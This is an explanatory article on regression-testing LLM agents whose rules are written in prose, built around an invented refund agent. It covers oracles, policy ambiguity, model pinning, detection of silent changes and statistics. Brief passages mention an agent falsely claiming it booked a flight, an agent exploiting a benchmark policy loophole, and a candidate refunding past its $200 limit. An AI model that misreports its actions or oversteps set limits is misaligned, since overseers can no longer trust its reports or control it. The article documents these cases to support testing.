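# Regression testing for AI agents whose behavior is specified in natural language

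## What a regression is when an agent's rules are written in prose

Regression testing means re-running tests after changing software to find out whether the change broke something that used to work. For ordinary code, the routine is old and fairly settled. A team keeps a set of inputs with known correct outputs, runs the new version on them, and investigates every output that differs.

Ordinary regression tests can miss changes in an AI agent's behavior. Here, an agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools (functions that fetch information or act on another system), guided by a prompt and some surrounding code. Many of its rules are written in ordinary language in the prompt, tool descriptions or instruction files, and together they form its prose policy. A product manager can change that policy by editing one sentence, and an engineer can change the agent's abilities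 by requesting a newer model. Neither change touches the code that ordinary tests cover. In July 2026, Andrew Donheiser of Red Hat described a hypothetical update that passes every unit test but makes the agent run a search whenever a customer types "Hello". Unit tests miss this fault because they replace the model with canned responses, so they never test the model's decision to search.

### The parts of an agent

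Take an invented refund agent for an online shop. It has four tools: `lookup_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` and `escalate`, which hands the case to a human. Its policy has five rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any account action.
2. Refund only within 30 days of delivery.
3. Send refunds above $200 to a human.
4. Never reveal another customer's data.
5. Be courteous and brief.

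The team that runs it is considering two changes. Change A adds the sentence "resolve requests on first contact whenever possible" to the prompt. Change B keeps the prompt the same and replaces the model with its successor. Until now the agent has used a pinned version, meaning a model requested by a fixed, dated name instead of a name that moves to the newest release. The agent the team now trusts is the baseline, and the changed agent under test is the candidate.

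*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) represents an agent as a tuple, A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, T is the set of tools, and μ is the model with its version and sampling settings. The last element, ω, is the orchestration logic, which is the code that passes tool results back to the model, retries failed calls and decides when a run is over. Change A alters π and change B alters μ, but a test result reflects the whole tuple. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that a test of an agent evaluates the model and its surrounding code working together.

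A change to any of the four can change the agent's behavior. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that rewording a tool's description, without changing the tool, increased its use as much as tenfold in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. A casual rewording should usually have a smaller effect, but few teams would think to test a tool description. The evidence for orchestration is less clear. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on the benchmark CORE-Bench after a researcher moved it to less constrained surrounding code, but Anthropic also fixed grading bugs at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the code.

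The prompt and the model also interact. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a search result is relevant, and measures how many correct judgments are lost when a newer version replaces an older one. One of the two prompts compared produced much higher regression rates than the other in nearly all model families. With the prompt that caused fewer regressions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments, so a rollback also needs testing.

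### Why the old answer cannot serve as the expected answer

Two replies to the same customer message can be worded differently and be equally good, so change B can't be tested by sending the candidate last month's messages and checking whether its replies match the baseline's word for word. The baseline itself will write "Your $45 refund is on its way" one day and "I've refunded the $45" another. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many outputs are acceptable for one input, and which ones are acceptable can depend on the context and on who is asking.

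Text comparison can also pass a bad run, which is a worse fault. If the candidate writes "Your $45 refund is on its way", word for word as before, but never calls `issue_refund`, the text matches and the customer gets no money. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the world afterwards, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Huo and colleagues add that many failures show only in the trace, the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, arguments, tool results and final answer. An agent that refunds the right amount and then verifies the customer's identity leaves the same final message and the same database as one that verifies it first.

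A test that requires the same sequence of tool calls as before can fail an agent that is still behaving correctly. Anthropic tried checks like this and found them too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers had not foreseen.

Software engineers call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever decides whether a run was acceptable, such as a piece of code, a person or another model. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function from a record of inputs and observations to true or false, where "partial" means that it gives no verdict for some records. They measure it against a hypothetical ground truth that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. Exact text matching is far from complete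 for an agent, and it is also unsound because it ignores the tool calls. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a better oracle with reasonable effort. Prose policies are a difficult source for one because, as Barr and colleagues observe, written documentation is often partial and ambiguous.

Regression testing normally avoids having to define correct behavior by using the previous version as the oracle. Barr and colleagues point out that this works only for some changes. When a programmer fixes a fault and the requirements stay the same, the old oracle still applies. A new feature requires adding to the old oracle. When the requirements themselves change, the old and new oracles must disagree on at least one case, and somebody has to work out which.

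Change B leaves the requirements alone, so the team can expect everything of the candidate that it expected of the baseline. With change A, the team added a sentence because it wanted something to be different, so some old expectations may now be out of date, such as the expectation that the agent asks a clarifying question before acting. The $200 rule surely still applies, but the new sentence leaves that unstated. Unless the team writes down which behavior it meant to change, no test can separate the intended effect of change A from its damage.

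### Changed, worse, or never settled

Three customers write to the refund agent after change A.

The first customer wants a $45 refund for a broken lamp. The baseline asked whether she would prefer a replacement, but the candidate verifies her identity and refunds her immediately. The behavior has changed, but nothing in the policy makes the new behavior worse.

The second customer wants $260 back for a coat. The baseline escalated such requests. The candidate issues the refund itself, which resolves the matter on first contact but breaks the $200 rule. This is a behavioral regression, a change that makes the agent worse at something important that it used to do correctly.

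In the third case, a customer returns two chairs from one order at $130 each. The baseline added the two amounts and escalated, while the candidate issues two refunds of $130. That is a violation if the limit applies to each order, but not if it applies to each refund, and the policy doesn't specify which. The policy was ambiguous before change A, but this went unnoticed because the baseline added the amounts together.

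Teams confuse the first two events mostly because they look at totals. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, followed single test items as one model rewrote another's prompt. They count recoveries (wrong before, right after), regressions (right before, wrong after) and churn, the sum of the two. On a legal classification task with 49 test items, the revised prompt led to 8 recoveries and 9 regressions for GPT-4o-mini, so its total fell by only one. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of their nine configurations. They used a single random seed, so some of this churn may be ordinary variation between runs, which needs separate statistics. The rewrites also went further than adding one sentence. Still, a flat total is poor evidence that an edit did nothing.

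Bhardwaj's definition of a regression, which allows for variation, is that the candidate's probability of passing falls below the baseline's by more than a chosen margin δ, or p_new < p_base − δ. If the baseline escalates 97% of requests above $200 and the team sets δ at two percentage points, a candidate whose true rate is below 95% has regressed. The formula assumes that someone can tell a pass from a failure, which is difficult in the case of the chairs.

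*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written policies, and finds 17 places where the text supports more than one defensible action. One airline clause allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents mostly read the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld compensation. The benchmark's answer key is based on the lenient reading, in which neither is required. On the two tasks that involve this clause, three models passed 1 of 24 runs in total.

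The average success rate was 37% on the seven affected airline tasks and 51% on the rest, and results on the affected tasks varied more between trials (1.62 times the variance). Seven tasks is a small sample, and most of the difference came from GPT-5, while the other two models lost only about five points. However, the airline policy forbids modifying a basic economy ticket but does not mention cancelling it and booking again, and the results on one task that depends on this omission matter a good deal for change B. GPT-5 passed 0 of 4 runs on that task and Mistral-Large-3 passed 3 of 4. A team swapping one model for the other would have recorded a large improvement or a large regression, depending on the direction, on behavior its policy did not address.

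Experts describe such cases differently. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight task by finding a loophole, and considers the result a better solution for the customer. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) describes the same run as technically valid but unintended.

Their experiment resembles the refund agent. They built 400 return scenarios around ambiguous passages in Amazon's real return policy and gave each to four models. All four reached the same resolution in only 4.2% of scenarios. Four-way agreement is a strict standard, but individual models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same model repeatedly, pairs of runs agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Two human annotators, who saw only the policies and ten of the tasks, also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. The study is relevant to change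 A as well, because it suggests that an instruction about manner can affect refunds. In all four models, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied significantly fewer requests than agents with a "direct" one.

When a test fails after a change, it helps to run the baseline on the same case several times before attributing the failure to the candidate. If the baseline also splits between two answers, the policy may be ambiguous, though a difficult case can produce the same split. Consistent baseline answers don't prove that the policy is clear, because a model can apply the same reading of an unclear rule every time.

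A team that finds an ambiguity should fix the policy sentence rather than the test. τ²-bench's maintainers individually revised all seven of Cao's tasks in their next release but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers. A line in the refund policy stating that the limit applies to the whole order would settle the case of the chairs and every later case like it. Tools can also keep an ambiguity from mattering, as with two that Cao found in the shop's policy. Neither ever affected a score, because the shop's tools rejected the second action that would have exposed it.

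### The 2023 toxicity study and the case for slices

The argument that language models need their own kind of regression testing goes back to a small study from 2023. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) examined what happens to a working prompt when the model behind it changes. They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family and treated each of the ten pairs as a possible update. On each model, they ran four prompts for labeling text as toxic or non-toxic, using 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions.

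Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. Of the individual predictions, 10.9% went from right to wrong, and when an update raised accuracy, it still broke at least one correct answer 87.9% of the time. That last figure sounds worse than it is, because an update counts even if it breaks only one answer in a thousand. The models are obsolete and the task involves no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) again found individual cases regressing under updates that can raise the average. It found no single measure, such as the model's confidence, that predicted which cases would regress across all tasks.

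Ma and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary regression testing does not carry over:

- **Correctness.** In ordinary software one broken test means a bug. With a model, single answers flip at every update, and a team that treated each flip as a bug would never finish.
- **Prompts.** The same update helps some prompts and hurts others. In 55% of updates the four prompts did not all move in the same direction, and the prompt that had been best on the online comments fell 8.7 points behind another on the newest model. A test result therefore has to record both the prompt version and the model version.
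- **Non-determinism.** The same input can give different outputs, so a test may pass and fail with no change at all. This does not explain the regressions away: in 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer in all twenty repeated runs.

Their remedy for the first of these was to group related cases into slices, measure each slice's pass rate, and fail a test only when a slice's rate drops by more than a set threshold. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub data but 90% of the regressions, so a moderator relying on the overall figure would have missed where the regressions were concentrated. The finer breakdown is weaker evidence. For instance, regressions were over-represented where the toxicity was aimed at code, but only about 16 discussions were of that type.

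In the refund agent, requests above $200 might make up 5% of the test cases. If change A causes the agent to mishandle half of them, the total score drops by 2.5 points, which a team could easily put down to chance, while the score for that slice drops by 50. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) follow the same reasoning in *Test Before You Deploy*, with categories based on risk. They ran 25 coding prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and authentication functions stayed stable across models, but tasks with structured output drifted. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. The check is rough, but for change B it suggests looking early at any output that other software has to parse. Someone still has to define the slices. Ma and colleagues had labels from an earlier study, and automated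 ways of finding slices are a separate subject.

Without an oracle, the team can test the refund agent in four main ways. A property check tests whether one rule held on every run it applies to, for example whether `verify_identity` succeeded before `issue_refund`, regardless of the customer or order. To test a metamorphic relation, the team changes the input in a known way, for example by rewriting a polite request as an angry one, and checks whether the decision stayed the same, as it should. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer for any single case. A reference trace is a recorded run that a person has approved, and the team checks whether the candidate's run differs from it in a way that matters. These three methods depend on someone having thought of the rule, relation or case beforehand. Behavioral diffing is meant to find changes nobody anticipated, so the team collects many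 outputs from the baseline and the candidate and looks for systematic differences between them.

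## Pinning model versions and noticing changes behind a pin

Whichever of these methods a team uses, it can blame a new failure on change A or change B only if nothing else changed at the same time. It therefore needs a manifest: a file, stored with the baseline's test results, that lists everything that could have affected them. Suppose the refund agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which it reaches through an API (the interface that accepts requests from other software). Its manifest might look like this:

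| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The name `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, the company serving it, and the API version |
| Prompt | The full text, including the five policy rules |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and argument formats of all four tools |
| Settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), reasoning effort, maximum reply length |
| Surrounding code | The exact revision |
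| Data | Dated copies of the help articles the agent searches and of the test orders |
| Judge | If a model grades the runs, its name, prompt and settings |
| Dates | When the team collected the runs |

The prompt belongs in the team's own repository. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told them to move the text into their own code. It scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down the same day. Tool definitions that come from a provider need similar care. In September 2026, Google replaced a ready-made agent with a version whose file tools had new names and edited ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files. It gave users of the old version 18 days to move.

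Teams may forget to pin the judge, because it isn't part of the agent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as judges on the same benchmark, and the two ordered about 5 of 45 pairs differently. Pinning the judge removes that difference, but some variation remains, since the two versions also reversed 5.2% and 3.6% of their own verdicts when rerun.

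The serving date matters because a model's name may not fully identify the system that produced an answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers from ten models and treated the serving date, model version and request settings as part of the system being measured.

### What a pinned name keeps fixed

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company doesn't update the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing model name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. Anthropic says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behavior and are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts acting differently.

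Checking a model name for a date no longer reliably shows whether it is pinned. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed version, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated release of that model.

A model's behavior can change greatly behind an alias, a name that the provider can point at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. Between the two tests, the mix of harmful and helpful behavior in its long conversations flipped.

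Even a full version number may not keep an agent on the same model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. On October 8 it deprecated the model and announced that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that had pinned the older name would have undergone change B within eight weeks of the release, without editing anything or seeing an error message. On its separate cloud platform, Google typically returns an error for a retired name, which is better for regression testing because somebody will notice that the agent has stopped.

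### Comparing samples of text

A customer can't inspect the weights behind an API, so a test for undisclosed changes has to work from the responses. The most direct approach is to collect responses at two times and test whether the same model could have produced both samples.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts, about ten completions of each prompt per sample, and at most 50 tokens per completion (a token is a word or part of a word). For two completions of the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old completion should match a new one about as well as two old ones match each other. With k as the number of matching positions, the distance between the samples is:

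D = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The tester pools the old and new completions, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes D to see how large it could get by chance. A change is likely if the real D is larger than nearly all of the values from the random splits.

In simulations, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against differences caused by watermarking the output or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of the weights Meta had released, and in some cases it differed more than a different model's output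 would have. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The same test works with the refund agent's own prompts, which makes it more relevant to the team than a test on unrelated text, but a pass covers only those prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't prove the provider is serving the model it claims to.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses cruder measurements and far more text. It computes a feature such as word count for every text, then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the feature's whole distribution in two samples. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count alone was usually enough to detect a difference of three percentage points in the share of text from a newer model. This could help detect a provider gradually moving its traffic to a new model. The experiment used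 old OpenAI text-completion models, so the exact figure may not carry over.

Dima and colleagues also edited the system prompt of a Llama 3 70B model that wrote book reviews. When they added a line calling the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and telling it to ignore that description, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42, although the individual reviews looked normal. A line about being the brightest and happiest also lowered average sentiment, to 0.48, so the direction of a shift doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

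It is safer to compute word counts from responses to fixed test prompts than from customer conversations the team already stores, because a change in what customers ask could also set off the alarm if the team used stored conversations.

### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These numbers hold much more information than the one token that the model happened to choose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

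1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this several times to get a reference batch.
2. Do the same later to get a new batch.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each batch, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
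5. Average those differences over all tokens to get a score, S.
6. Shuffle the responses between the batches many times, as in the text test, to see how often chance produces an S at least as large.

The request must be repeated because log probabilities vary between identical requests, depending on the server's hardware and the other requests it is processing. Even the prompt "x" can reveal a change, because fine-tuning (further training) and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which affects its response to almost any prompt.

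Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, while Gao and colleagues' text test scored 0.670, largely because many of the alterations were tiny, down to a single step of fine-tuning. A quiz of 100 algebra questions did nearly as well as log-probability tracking, at 0.878, and the confidence intervals overlap. The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. Checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the text test and $332 for the quiz.

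They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers, hourly, for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 samples with the next 24, or roughly one day with the next. They flagged a change when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. The first condition prevents false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy, and the second filters out small shifts. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, which is a large change, so the field study would have missed many of the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory.

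It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. That is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed by provider. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, or roughly one every four years per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years, or about one a year per endpoint.

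No provider confirmed a specific change. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of them about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 detections are therefore statistical and haven't been independently checked.

None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, showed any change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) later reported inconsistent results from that same pinned version. Under the same protocol, the effect under study averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. This is a single case, though, and exact zeros could also come from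 a bug in the measurement code. A log-probability monitor running in those weeks might have shown whether the model had changed.

### Watching inputs where the model is nearly tied

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which detects changes using only the output tokens.

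At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, tiny numerical differences between requests decide which one comes out. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then the same token comes out every time. B3IT uses such inputs, called border inputs, as tripwires:

1. Send many very short inputs at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that give more than one distinct first token.
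2. Choose five of them and sample each 50 times, to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, sample each of the five three times and compare the token frequencies with the record.

The mathematics shows why ties matter so much. For a small change to the weights in direction h, Chauvin and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well any test of one output token can do:

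SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ(JᵀΣJ)h

Here τ is the temperature, J describes how the tokens' scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes how much the output token varies. When one token clearly scores highest, Σ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/τ² grows, so the signal vanishes as the temperature falls. If tokens tie for the highest score, Σ stays above zero, and the signal grows without limit for almost every direction of change in the weights.

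The simplest version of the test raises an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample and not in the other. A sample of three draws from an evenly tied pair has a one-in-four chance of containing only one of the tokens, so this rule would give frequent false alarms. B3IT instead averages the differences in token frequency over the five inputs.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only output text, Gao and colleagues' test run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 live endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different,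 larger one.

For a team that depends on a single endpoint, the price differences hardly matter, because even the quiz costs less than a dollar a day. Access to the settings a method needs matters more. B3IT found border inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and the newest version of the API rejects the setting altogether. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. B3IT also costs more on models that reason before answering, and it fails if the provider hides the reasoning. For many current closed models, the remaining option is to compare samples of text, which is less sensitive to small changes but can use the refund agent's own prompts.

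### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that the responses to the test inputs have changed, not necessarily that the refund agent got worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text. A new type of graphics card could also trigger an alarm without affecting any refunds. The extreme sensitivity of these methods is useful to an auditor but can be a nuisance to a team that only wants to know whether the agent still escalates requests above $200.

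A test that detects no change is also limited evidence that nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten its model's replies without affecting the first token. Safety classifiers can also change behind a pin, and a test that sends only the letter "x" could miss this, because "x" is unlikely to trigger a classifier, while an angry customer's message might.

A monitor on the model also doesn't cover the rest of the agent. If a colleague edits a help article so that the refund period reads 14 days instead of 30, the agent may start refusing valid refunds while every measurement of the model stays the same. Change A and a reworded tool description can also alter the agent's behavior without affecting those measurements. The manifest covers these parts if a script regularly compares it with the running system.

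### Responding to an alarm

The team should first repeat the measurement and check the provider's changelog. It should also compare the manifest with the live agent, since a change of API version or hosting company can look like a change of model.

If the alarm persists, the team should rerun the refund tests several times per case and use a significance test to compare the results with the stored baseline. The old model may no longer be available, and a baseline with only one run per case will then be of little use because nobody can tell how much its results varied. The team should therefore collect repeated runs while the pin is still stable, and keep the full traces so that it can apply new checks to them later.

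If the agent's behavior has not become worse, the team records a new baseline date and takes a new reference sample for the monitor. If it has, the team should treat the event like change B and look for another version that passes. With an open-weight model, the team can also change hosts or run the original weights itself.

### When a pinned version retires

Pinned models don't stay available for long. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models around a year after release. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail. On November 23, 2026, it announced that Opus 4.5 would be retired 60 days later, on January 22, 2027, so the refund team's change B now has a deadline. Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform set their own dates for the same models.

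OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. The page that states this policy lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a field that a script can check, and checking it is safer than relying on somebody to read an email.

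The replacement model may well be worse at something. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 changes in trustworthiness benchmark scores between successive generations of open chat models. Scores moved by 8 points on average, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. These were general benchmarks, not agent tasks, but the results give no reason to assume that a newer model will follow the refund policy better.

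Ideally the team would change only the model and keep the rest of the manifest the same. This is impossible for an agent that runs at temperature zero, because Opus 5.5, the replacement that Anthropic recommends, doesn't accept that setting. The team can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new temperature by also running Opus 4.5 at its default temperature and comparing Opus 5.5 with that run. Changes to the prompt can wait until this comparison is done.

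The judge needs a similar overlap. If its model is about to be retired, the team should have the old and new judges grade the same stored traces while both are still available. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the team could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the agent.

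## Comparing two versions whose runs vary

Even with a complete manifest, the refund agent won't behave the same way every time. Suppose the baseline and the candidate each handle the same $260 request ten times, and the baseline escalates nine times while the candidate escalates eight times. This is almost no evidence against change B, because a baseline that escalates 90% of the time will escalate eight times or fewer in about a quarter of batches of ten.

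### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, which should remove this randomness.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group requests into batches. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can change the result because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Tiny rounding differences of this kind break the near-ties in B3IT's border inputs. The lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens,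 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

When the lab forced the additions into the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds. Teams that host their own model can use a similar mode in SGLang, a program for serving models, which is described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Deterministic output helps with debugging, but it doesn't replace repeated testing. Real customers will phrase the $260 request in many ways, and a deterministic agent can still escalate for one phrasing and refund for another.

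Small differences matter more in agents than in single answers, because each step depends on the previous ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two temperature-zero runs of a coding agent that matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

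The agent's environment also varies. For example, a tool may time out on a busy machine. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the loosest and strictest limits. The later Terminal-Bench 4.0 has recalibrated time, processor and memory limits and produces fewer timeouts and errors.

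Many agent tests use a second language model to play the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each task was run only once per simulated customer, so some of the 15-point gap is noise, but the gap is too large to be noise alone. Other benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of customer model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), changing it gave standard deviations of only 1.4 and 2.2 points on two measures, and *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread.

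Simulated customers also make mistakes. Human reviewers for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations, although only 12% and 13% had errors that made the task impossible. The most common mistake in Jain and Sandhu's tests was volunteering information too early, which barely affected the score. That mistake could still hide a regression in the refund agent, because if the customer opens with her name and order number, the test can't show whether the candidate still asks for them. The manifest should therefore record the simulated customer's model and prompt, and both versions should be tested with the same simulated customer.

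### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's best and worst overall scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably narrow this range. A team that ran each version only once could easily report a three-point regression even if the two versions were identical.

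Results on single cases vary much more between runs than total scores do. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five repeats of one configuration, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some repeats and failed in others.

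Three runs are often too few as well. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Given the differences they observed between agents, comparisons based on three runs favored the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers come from a single task with a continuous score, so they don't transfer directly to pass-or-fail tests, which need their own calculation.

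### The pass rate and three verdicts

If the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, its observed pass rate p̂ is 90%. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower, and the Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 passes in 50 runs, the interval goes from 78.6% to 95.7%.

Bhardwaj turns this interval into three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets the verdict "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85%:

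| Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 56.2% to 80.9% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The last two rows have the same observed rate, 90%, and differ only in the amount of evidence. A team using this rule must set the required rate somewhat below the rate it expects, because an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% will almost never pass a 90% requirement, however many times the team runs it.

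A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that breaks a rule in 5.8% of runs still has a 5% chance of following it in 50 straight runs, since 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 runs without a failure. This matters for rules such as never revealing another customer's data, where even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable.

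### Testing for a drop between versions

To compare two versions, the team first chooses the smallest drop it wants to detect, δ. It also chooses a false-alarm rate α, the chance of reporting a regression when the versions are equally good, and the power it wants for a drop of size δ. If p_b and p_c are the true pass rates of the baseline and the candidate, each version needs about this many runs:

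n = (z_α + z_power)² · [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

For 5% false alarms and 90% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. A drop from 90% to 80% then requires 8.564 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215 runs per version. The same calculation for other drops gives:

| Drop from a 90% baseline | Runs per version for 90% power | Power with 30 runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| To 85% | 746 | 15% |
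| To 80% | 215 | 29% |
| To 75% | 106 | 47% |
| To 60% | 32 | 89% |

Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per test case in routine checks and says this gives adequate power to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. But that many runs would miss a 15-point drop more often than not in a comparison of two versions with a 90% baseline.

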